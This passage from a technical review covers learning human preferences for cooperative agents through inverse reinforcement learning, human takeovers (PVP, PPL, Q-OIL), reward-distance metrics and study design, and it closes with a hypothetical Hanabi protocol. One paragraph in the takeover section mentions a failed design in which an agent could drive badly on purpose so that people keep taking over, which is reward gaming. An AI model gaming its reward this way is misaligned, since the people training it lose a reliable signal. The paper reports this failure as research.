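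IRL could therefore infer the target, and targeted intervention could help the team reach it. An intervention may also produce evidence that the old recordings lack, as when the learner in Kleine Büning and colleagues' maze unlocks different doors.

### Learning from a takeover

With takeovers, a person shows what they want while the agent is working. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe a way to learn from this without a reward function. The method, PVP, dates from 2023 and has since become a common baseline. It works as follows:

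1. The agent proposes an action. If the person does nothing, the agent carries it out and stores what happened.
2. If the person presses a button, they take control. The system stores both the person's action and the action that the agent wanted to take.
3. A value network learns to give the person's action a value of +1 and the overridden action a value of −1.
4. Temporal-difference learning spreads these values to earlier steps by moving the value of each action towards γ times the value of the best action available next.
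5. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest value.

For a state s, step 3 minimises

(Q(s, person's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, overridden action) + 1)².

Suppose a driver steers around a parked car, and γ is 0.9. The driver's action gets a value of about 1, the action one step before it gets 0.9, and the action two steps before it gets 0.81. The agent can therefore learn about moments when nobody corrected it. Half of each training batch comes from takeovers, so the agent doesn't forget a brief correction as it collects more data from its own driving.

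Peng and colleagues also considered giving a reward of +1 for every step of human control. This failed because an agent can maximise the reward by driving so badly that the person always takes over. The −1 labels in PVP discourage the overridden actions, but they don't remove the problem entirely. In the example, the step that brought the agent too close to the parked car also gets a value of 0.9, because a good correction was available afterwards.

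The values also don't show how much the person cares. A takeover that prevents a crash and one that corrects a slightly uncomfortable turn both produce +1 and −1. Inferring a reward function would require a model of when people choose to intervene.

### Driving results

People trained PVP in several simulated environments. The table shows results from MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic and obstacles, where they used a keyboard. The tests took place on new roads without human help. HG-DAgger copies only the person's corrections, while intervention-weighted regression gives them extra weight. TD3 and SAC are standard reinforcement learning methods with access to a handwritten reward:

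| Method | Steps under human control | Total steps | Crashes in training | Success in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 86% |
| PVP without spreading values | 13,500 | 40,500 | 70 | 22% |
| PVP with the handwritten reward added | 12,800 | 40,000 | 30 | 76% |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 47% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 5% |
| TD3 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 70% |
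| SAC | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% |

PVP succeeded slightly more often than SAC, with 4% as many steps and far fewer crashes. Without spreading the values, its success rate fell from 86% to 22%. The comparison with the other takeover methods is less certain because each of those appears to have been run only once.

In CARLA, another driving simulator, PVP reached the destination in 73% of tests after 24,000 steps. Intervention-weighted regression reached it in 60%, and TD3 never reached it, even after a million steps. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a person trained PVP to drive in 16 minutes and was in control for 1,200 of the 20,000 steps. PVP also learned to find and open a door in a simple grid world, where the standard method failed. In a user study, participants rated PVP's compliance with their intentions at 4.8 out of 5, compared with 3 to 4 for the other takeover methods.

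These results show that people can communicate a goal through takeovers, but the researchers had told participants the task and the measure of success. The experiments therefore don't test whether PVP can learn a personal preference, such as a passenger's wish to take corners more slowly.

PVP also assumes that a person approves whenever they don't take over, although they may be distracted or may not think a small annoyance is worth correcting. Peng and colleagues assume that people always pay attention and demonstrate what they want, and they found that poor demonstrations damage learning.

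### Making each correction count for more

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, moved PVP from simulators to real robots. They added a term that makes the robot imitate the person's corrections directly. They tested the method on a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot, and the tasks were to follow a person and to move forward without hitting anyone. Training took less than 15 minutes per task and needed no reward or earlier training.

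*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) addresses a different inefficiency. An agent that makes a mistake often repeats it moments later, so the person has to correct it repeatedly. The paper's method, PPL, shows the driver where the car will be over the next second if it continues as planned. If the driver takes over, PPL assumes they would prefer their own action to the agent's both now and at the next few predicted positions. It trains the agent on these comparisons, using a Bradley–Terry-type formula, and on the driver's actual corrections.

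With real drivers in MetaDrive, PPL succeeded in 76% of tests after 10,000 steps, of which the driver controlled 2,900. PVP succeeded in 46% and needed the driver for 4,900 steps. In an ablation with a computer driver, the full PPL method succeeded in 81% of tests. A version that copied the driver's action at the predicted positions, but didn't learn which action to avoid, succeeded in 36%.

The best results came from applying each correction to four predicted steps, or 0.4 seconds. With fewer steps, the agent learned too little from each takeover, and with many more, it applied corrections where they no longer made sense. For example, a sharp left turn may avoid a parked car now but put the agent in the wrong lane a second later. Like PVP, PPL assumes that the person always knows and demonstrates the best action.

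### What people mean when they take over

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers compared the people's corrections with the best actions according to a separately trained expert.

People mostly intervened after the robot had stopped making progress. The robot's latest action was about as good at a takeover as at other times. Suppose a robot spends twenty seconds failing to grasp an onion, then moves towards it correctly just as the person loses patience and takes over. PVP would give this correct movement a value of −1.

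The corrections were also often suboptimal. After a person's action, the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from its goal. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant, so many of PVP's labels would favour the worse action.

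"Better" here means only that the robot finishes sooner. A person who moves the arm slowly around a glass may prefer to be careful, but this analysis would count the detour as a mistake. The findings are therefore stronger evidence that people teach a known task imperfectly than that their takeovers misrepresent what they want.

Teegavarapu and colleagues used the first finding to build a more realistic human proxy model, which intervenes when progress stalls. Tests with it ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with four real people, although PVP was not among the six. The model was much less reliable at predicting individual takeovers. It anticipated 61% of them, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were actual takeovers. A model that reacts to single bad actions did worse on both measures, at 45% and 11%.

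Their learning method, Q-OIL, treats a takeover as a suggestion of actions to try. It gives the person's actions a small bonus and uses two value networks. One learns only from the task reward. The other also learns from the bonus, but takes its estimates of future value from the first, so the bonus can't spread back to the mistakes that led to the takeover. When one person trained a pair of real robot arms to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of trials and the best baseline in none. The person was in control for 18% of the steps with Q-OIL and 25% with the baseline.

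Q-OIL needs a task reward, whereas one of PVP's main attractions is that it does not. Q-OIL's bonus fades as takeovers become rare, so the robot ends up pursuing the original task. This protects the robot from bad advice, but a preference that the task reward leaves out will have little lasting influence. M3HF's treatment of human comments has the same limitation.

Other recent work also treats corrections more cautiously. *ROVE* (2026) assumes that corrections of humanoid robots vary in quality, because controlling so many joints is hard. *BEE* (2026) notes that a person's correction can be more reliable for some parts of a movement than for others. *UniIntervene* (2026) gives most of the supervision to a learned module, which overrides the robot when it becomes less likely to succeed, and leaves the rest to a person. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), also learns when to return control.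 These two systems save human effort, but a module that assesses task progress can't detect a preference that nobody has built into it.

### From one agent to a team

In all of these takeover experiments, one person supervises a single robot, car or game character, so the evidence for human takeover in cooperative teams is indirect. Extending PVP to a team would create at least two new problems.

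One problem is that several agents may need the same person's attention at once. In MetaDrive, the human driver in the PVP experiment was in control for 37% of the training steps. If one person supervised four such cars, and each needed help 37% of the time independently of the others, at least two would need help at once about 47% of the time.

The other is that a good correction may depend on what a teammate is doing. Suppose two robots must bring the same ingredient, and a person overrides the first robot whenever their choices don't match. If the second robot is about to bring onions, onions get +1 and tomatoes −1, and the labels are reversed if it is about to bring tomatoes. When both cases are equally common and the first robot can't see its partner's choice, the labels average out to 0 for both ingredients, so it learns nothing from the corrections. A value network that takes the partner's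 action as an input could learn to match it, but would need corrections for many more combinations.

A person could instead take over just one robot and let the others adapt, which would combine takeover with targeted intervention. The person's actions would replace the handwritten bonus, and the team would need only one supervisor. But the other robots would still have to learn whether the person brought onions because they like them or because the team needed them at that moment.

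## Setting up a fair comparison

A study that compares IRL with a proxy or an intervention should change only the method. Existing comparisons often fail to do this. In the 2026 altruism study, most of the new method's advantage came from recordings of extra groups. AssistanceZero had far more practice than the main method it was compared with, and the study of targeted intervention had no IRL baseline.

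### State the claim

The claim that IRL works better than a written reward is too vague to test, because it could mean that IRL recovers preferences more accurately or that it produces better teammates for the same amount of human effort.

A testable version might be that, after two hours of people's time, agents trained on an inferred reward follow an unstated convention with new partners at least 10 percentage points more often than agents trained on a written reward, and score at most one point less. Researchers should fix the thresholds before they see any results.

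### List what each method receives

| Method | Input from people | Help that is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| IRL from recordings | Demonstrations | A list of reward features, an assumed β and often a simulator |
| Written reward | Rules | The designer's knowledge of the task and the test |
| Comparisons | Labels | Somebody's choice of which runs to compare |
| Human takeover | Overrides | A supervisor who already knows the task |
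| Targeted intervention | A desired outcome | A way to measure it, and the choice of agent to guide |

A method's description can leave out some of its inputs. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) presents Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which trains an agent with 32 other agents and with earlier, less skilled versions of them. FCP needs no recordings of people, but it needs the game's reward function. Strouse and colleagues say it doesn't infer preferences.

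The methods should also have the same knowledge of the dynamics (how actions change the state). If one method needs a simulator, the others should get the same simulator, or the study should include a second round in which no method has one.

Whether a method can ask the experts questions can matter even more. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some two-player zero-sum games, no method that only has recordings can get close to a Nash equilibrium, even with unlimited recordings and known dynamics. A learner that can ask the experts what they would do in unrecorded situations doesn't have this problem. If only one method in a study can ask such questions, its better result could come from the extra information rather than the algorithm.

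### Equalise human effort

People's time is usually the scarcest input, so it is a natural budget for the comparison. The budget should count all the time people spend paying attention, for everyone whose knowledge ends up in the reward, including the designer who writes it. For example, at ten steps per second, the person who trained PVP in MetaDrive steered for 24 minutes but had to pay attention for 67. A fair comparison would therefore give a competing method 67 minutes of demonstrations.

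The ranking may also depend on the time budget. A written rule might work well after ten minutes and hardly improve with more time, while IRL might need an hour to work at all. Results for 30 minutes, one hour and two hours would show where the ranking changes.

Researchers should report computing time separately from human effort, since FCP saves human effort by first training a large set of practice partners. They should also give every method the same number of tuning runs. Otherwise, they may compare a carefully tuned version of their own method with default versions of the others.

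### Choose baselines

Agents trained only on the task score show what the team achieves without any information about preferences. A comparison with behaviour cloning on the same recordings shows whether inferring a reward works better than copying the recorded behaviour.

A third useful baseline is the method with one part removed, which shows whether that part was responsible for the result. Strouse and colleagues kept the learning algorithm and network the same and varied only the practice partners. When they left out the less skilled versions of those partners, deliveries per episode fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a simulated person and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that acted at random.

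The study also needs an upper reference point. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a "gold standard" agent with the same simulated person they used for testing. Its results showed how high a team could score with that imperfect partner. If a team scores 40 with an agent trained on the task score, 60 with the gold standard and 55 with a new method, the new method has closed (55 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 75% of the gap.

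### Task return and compliance

Task return is the total reward the team earns in the game. It leaves out any preference that the game doesn't score, and it can be high even with a poor agent if a skilled person makes up for its faults. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* that people often do a weak agent's work themselves, so they also asked participants to rate each agent. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, two kinds of agent completed a similar number of deliveries with people, but participants significantly preferred the kind trained with a model of human play.

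Compliance measures how often the team does what the person wants when it has the chance:

compliance = correct actions / opportunities.

An agent could satisfy the Hanabi bonus by never giving hints. Dividing by the number of opportunities avoids this loophole. Researchers should also report this number, because an agent may learn to avoid situations where the convention applies.

Measuring compliance doesn't show how much a violation matters to the person. It also treats a rule as binding even when a sensible partner would break it, for example when a different hint would win the game.

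### Distance between reward functions

Researchers can check an inferred reward directly by comparing it with the true one, but subtracting one from the other would count harmless shaping and rescaling as errors.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, which first removes potential-based shaping from both rewards. It then calculates their correlation ρ across a chosen mix of states and actions, and converts it into a distance:

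EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. EPIC ignores the dynamics, so it also compares rewards for impossible events, such as an onion jumping from the shelf into the pot. A learned reward can be inaccurate for events outside its training data, so *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes DARD, a variant that takes the dynamics into account.

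Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with stronger guarantees. One version replaces each reward with

c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s),

where V is the long-run value of a state under a fixed reference policy, such as choosing at random. The result is how much better an action is than what the reference policy would do on average. STARC then divides all these numbers by their overall size and measures the distance between the two sets.

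The earlier example of shaping, with the cook and the onion, shows how this works. Suppose the cook can pick up the onion or leave, and after picking it up can put it in the pot or throw it away. With γ = 0.9 and a random reference policy, the true and shaped rewards lead to the same values of c:

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward | c for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 0 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
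| Leave | 0 | 0 | −2.25 |
| Put in the pot | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Throw away | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The STARC distance is therefore 0, as it should be.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a small distance d limits the harm from using the wrong reward. If the inferred reward ranks a new policy at least as high as an old one, switching to the new policy loses at most

U · d · (true value of the best policy − true value of the worst),

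where U is a constant for the environment. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some switch would do substantial harm. In tests with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for this version of STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

Estimates of reward distance from samples can be much too high. In a simulated robot-arm task, STARC's estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0. The estimate for opposite rewards was 1.71, and all the rewards were ranked as expected. Researchers should therefore report estimates for a known equivalent reward and a known opposite reward alongside the estimate for the reward they are studying.

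Skalse and colleagues leave games with several agents for future work, and in these games the STARC distance can depend on the partner's policy. In the stag hunt, for example, Freihaut and Ramponi's first misleading reward always favours Stag. If the partner hunts stag, the true reward also favours Stag and the distance is 0, but if the partner hunts hare, the true reward favours Hare and the distance is as large as possible. Anyone reporting a distance for a team should therefore describe the teammates' policies, and preferably report the distance for several of them.

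### The Nash imitation gap

*On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (2023) proposed the Nash imitation gap for very large populations, and Freihaut and Ramponi use it for multi-agent IRL. For the team's learned policies π̂, it is

gap(π̂) = maxᵢ max_πᵢ [Vᵢ(πᵢ, π̂₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π̂)].

Vᵢ is agent i's value under the true reward, and π̂₋ᵢ are the teammates' learned policies. The inner maximum is over the policies agent i could switch to, and the outer maximum is over agents, so the gap is the most that any one agent could gain by switching. It is 0 exactly when the learned policies form a Nash equilibrium.

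In Garrido-Merchán's game, suppose the first robot has learned to play A and the second to play B, so both get −20. The first could get 6 by switching to B, a gain of 26. The second could get 10 by switching to A, a gain of 30. The gap is the larger gain, 30. If both robots play C, the gap is 0 because neither can do better alone, even though each gets 4 instead of 10. A study of cooperation should therefore never report the gap without the return.

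Calculating the gap requires the true reward, which researchers know for simulated players but not for people. In a large game, they also have to train a new agent to search for the best switch. This gives only a lower limit on the gap, since a better switch may exist.

Accurate imitation doesn't guarantee a small gap. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) constructs a cooperative game in which a learned team visits every state exactly as often as the experts but earns −1 per step instead of an average of 2/3, because its members choose mismatched actions.

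They also prove a more encouraging result for experts whose policies are best whatever their teammates do. The gap is then at most proportional to nε/(1 − γ)², where n is the number of agents and ε is the error in copying their actions. But conventions don't meet this condition, because the right action depends on what the partner does.

### What happens when a teammate deviates

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, show that a learned team can match the experts' returns and still respond very differently to a change in one member's behaviour. They imagine a coordinator, such as a navigation app, that recommends an action to each agent. The value gap is the largest loss to any agent when everybody follows the learned recommendations instead of the experts'. Regret is the most that any agent could gain by ignoring its recommendations:

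regret(σ) = maxᵢ max_φ [Jᵢ(σ, φ) − Jᵢ(σ)].

Here σ is the coordinator's policy, φ is one agent's way of deviating from it, and Jᵢ is agent i's total reward. The regret gap is the learned team's regret minus the experts' regret. It equals the Nash imitation gap if the agents choose independently, any deviation is possible, and the experts are in a Nash equilibrium.

The paper's counterexample is a game for two agents with a shared reward, lasting H steps:

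1. The experts both start with action 1. This leads to a path without any rewards, so they earn 0.
2. If the first agent started with action 2 instead, the team would reach a junction that never appears in the recordings.
3. At the junction, the experts' policy is for both agents to take action 3. No single agent can then reach a reward by deviating.
4. The learned policy is for both to take action 1 at the junction. If the first agent takes action 2 instead, the team earns 1 point in each of the remaining H − 2 steps.

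The learned team takes the same actions as the experts in every recorded situation, so its returns match theirs under any reward function. But its regret is H − 2, or 48 points in a 50-step game, while the experts' regret is 0. More recordings of the same kind would not help. By contrast, Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap and value gap are identical when there is only one agent.

One way to control regret is to have recordings that cover every state. Another is to ask the experts what they would do after each deviation. Practice in a simulator is not enough, because it doesn't show how the experts would have reacted.

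High regret isn't always bad for a cooperative team. In the counterexample, the deviation benefits both agents, so the regret reflects a missed opportunity rather than a chance for one agent to exploit the other.

A kitchen example makes the difference clearer. Two cooks must match ingredients for ten rounds. A tomato soup is worth 1 to both, an onion soup is worth 2 and a mixed soup is worth nothing. The recordings contain only tomatoes. One robot always brings tomatoes, while another starts with tomatoes and then brings whatever its partner brought last:

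| Robot | Return if the partner brings tomatoes | Return if the partner brings onions | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brings tomatoes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows its partner | 10 | 18 | 8 |

The second robot has higher regret because its partner would gain 8 points by switching to onions. Most people would still prefer this robot as a teammate. Low regret is desirable when agents have conflicting goals and might abandon an agreement, as drivers might ignore a recommended route. For cooperation, researchers should also report the team's return when a partner deviates in specific ways, such as switching ingredients, making random mistakes or stopping for a minute.

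### Simulated people as test partners

Testing an agent with a human proxy model is cheaper than testing it with people, but an agent that trained with the same model can exploit its quirks. Carroll and colleagues tried to avoid this by splitting their recordings of human play in half and using behaviour cloning to build a model from each half, one for training and one for testing.

Even these closely related models differed enough to affect performance. An agent that planned its moves did well when it knew exactly how the test model behaved, but it got stuck in loops with the test model when it relied on the training model instead. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the two models probably resembled each other more than either resembled a real person.

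The simulated people also sometimes got stuck, so a rule made them move at random after three steps in the same position. An agent could learn to stand in a simulated partner's way until it moved. This would look like good coordination in a test with a similar simulated partner, but it would infuriate a human partner.

Liang and colleagues therefore ran their simulated tests without methods that had trained with a cloned human model, and used games with real people as the gold standard. But such training doesn't always give an advantage in simulation. FCP beat an agent trained with a human proxy model even when Strouse and colleagues paired each with another human proxy model.

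Human proxy models can also exaggerate the differences between methods. Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained with their human model did better overall with 60 real players than agents trained without human data, but the advantage was smaller than in simulation. They suggest that people learn to work around a partner's odd habits, which their simulated person could not do.

These tests remain common. For example, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports returns with human proxy models and with other agents. Researchers can make the results more trustworthy by building the test model from different people's recordings and with a different learning method.

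### Choose partners and changed conditions

Strouse and colleagues tested their agents with three kinds of unfamiliar partner: a simulated person, skilled agents, and agents that acted at random. These three are a good minimum for a game with one shared goal. A study of preferences also needs partners with different preferences.

Changing the task can change the ranking of methods. Strouse and colleagues found that FCP worked better with people than training with a cloned human model did. In a more complex kitchen that Liang and colleagues later added, with both onion and tomato soup, training with a cloned human model beat FCP and the other existing methods, but not Liang and colleagues' own best method.

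At least one test of IRL should change the dynamics and train new agents on the inferred reward, to show whether inferring the reward was worthwhile.

### When human trials are needed

Simulation is enough to support a claim that an algorithm recovers a known reward from simulated players, and it has the advantage that researchers can calculate the reward distance and the Nash imitation gap. Human trials are necessary when the claim concerns real people's preferences, effort or satisfaction, or when the competing methods have had unequal access to human proxy models.

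Carroll and colleagues paired each participant with only one kind of agent. Strouse and colleagues had each of their 114 participants play with every kind and state a preference after every two episodes. The second design controls for differences in skill between participants, but habits learned with one agent can carry over to the next. A random order spreads this effect across the agents without removing it, so researchers should also analyse each person's first game separately.

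### A hypothetical protocol for Hanabi

The following protocol is hypothetical, and its numbers are planning assumptions. It tests whether agents can learn a convention for protecting 5s in two-player Hanabi. Under this convention, a player must give a hint about their partner's oldest unhinted card if it is a 5. Half of the groups hint the card's number, and the other half hint its colour.

Hints can come to mean almost anything. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand. Assigning the two versions at random shows whether the agents learned from their group or would have preferred one kind of hint anyway. Researchers should first run pilot games to check that both versions allow similar scores.

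Ten pairs of experienced players take part, five for each version. Each arm receives two person-hours from each pair:

| Arm | How people spend the two hours | Agents trained on the result | Additional measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL | Playing four recorded games | Both | STARC distance |
| Written reward | Explaining their play to a designer, who writes a reward | Both | STARC distance |
| Comparisons | Judging 240 pairs of short clips | Both | STARC distance and accuracy on unused comparisons |
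| Targeted intervention | Same input as the written reward | One | Compliance of the unguided partner |
| Intervention with an inferred reward | Same input as IRL | One | STARC distance and compliance of the unguided partner |

A 15-minute game takes 30 person-minutes because two people play. For the written reward, a 40-minute interview also involves two people, so it takes 80 person-minutes and leaves the designer 40 minutes for writing. The designer must not know about the two versions beforehand.

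All arms use the same simulator, game score, learning algorithm, number of tuning runs and list of possible reward features. Most of these features have nothing to do with 5s. Each arm adds its own reward to the game score. The IRL method also has to model what each player can see. The baselines are agents trained only on the game score, agents trained by behaviour cloning on the four games, and agents trained on the correct convention.

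Methods given equal time can still receive different amounts of evidence. Suppose each game contains five opportunities to protect a 5, and the players take 16 of the 20 opportunities in four games. With β = 1, the estimated advantage of protecting the card is ln(16/4) ≈ 1.4, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.5. If all 240 comparisons concerned such moments and people also favoured protection 80% of the time, the interval would narrow to about 1.1 to 1.7. But a researcher who selected only those moments would be revealing the convention to be learned, so a program without access to it should choose the clips.

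The study has two stages. The first replaces the players with simulated ones whose rewards are known, so that researchers can calculate the STARC distance and estimate the Nash imitation gap. The second uses real people. In both stages, all arms report:

- the game score, out of 25
- compliance, separately for each agent
- the score after a partner makes random mistakes or uses the other version of the convention
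- the same results with four hint tokens instead of eight, after new training on the same reward.

In the final test, 40 new people learn one version of the convention. Each plays six games in random order and rates every partner. One game is with an agent trained only on the game score, and the others are with one agent from each arm. The analysis should treat the ten original pairs as the independent units, because training five agents from the same pair's data shows how much the algorithm's results vary but adds no information about people.

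The IRL, written-reward and two intervention arms form a two-by-two design that varies where the reward comes from and whether one agent or both train on it. This lets researchers separate the benefit of inferring a reward from the benefit of guiding one agent.

| Result | Claim it would favour |
|---|---|
| IRL beats the written reward | Recorded play contains something that people couldn't explain in the time |
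| The written reward beats IRL | For this convention, asking people is a better use of their time |
| IRL and behaviour cloning tie with eight hint tokens, but IRL wins with four | An inferred reward helps when conditions change |
| Guiding one agent works as well as training both on the same reward | One guided agent is enough to steer the team |
| Intervention with an inferred reward beats both IRL and ordinary targeted intervention | The two approaches work best together |
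| Comparisons beat IRL after two hours, but not with equal numbers of relevant choices | Comparisons save time, but each answer is no more informative |
| Two arms have equal scores and compliance, but people prefer one | People care about something that the study didn't measure |

The written reward has a good chance of performing best, because experienced players can probably state this rule in one sentence. IRL should be more useful for preferences that people struggle to explain, such as how much risk to take before discarding a card. A second round could test one of these, but researchers would have no assigned rule to check against and would rely more on people's ratings.

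### Questions for a reviewer

1. Which result would have counted against the claim, and did the researchers decide this in advance?
2. Did one method receive information that the others lacked, such as well-chosen features, clips or answers to questions?
3. Does the human budget include the time spent watching, explaining and designing?
4. Would the ranking be the same with half as much human time?
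5. Does the inferred reward work better than copying the recorded behaviour, especially after the task changes?
6. Did the training and test partners come from the same people's data?
7. How many opportunities did the agents have to comply with the preference?
8. If the study reports a reward distance, which teammates' policies did it assume?
9. If the Nash imitation gap is small, is the return also high?
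10. What happens when a teammate does something that never appears in the recordings?
11. How many independent groups of people supplied the data?
12. If the conclusion is about what people want, did any real people judge the result?
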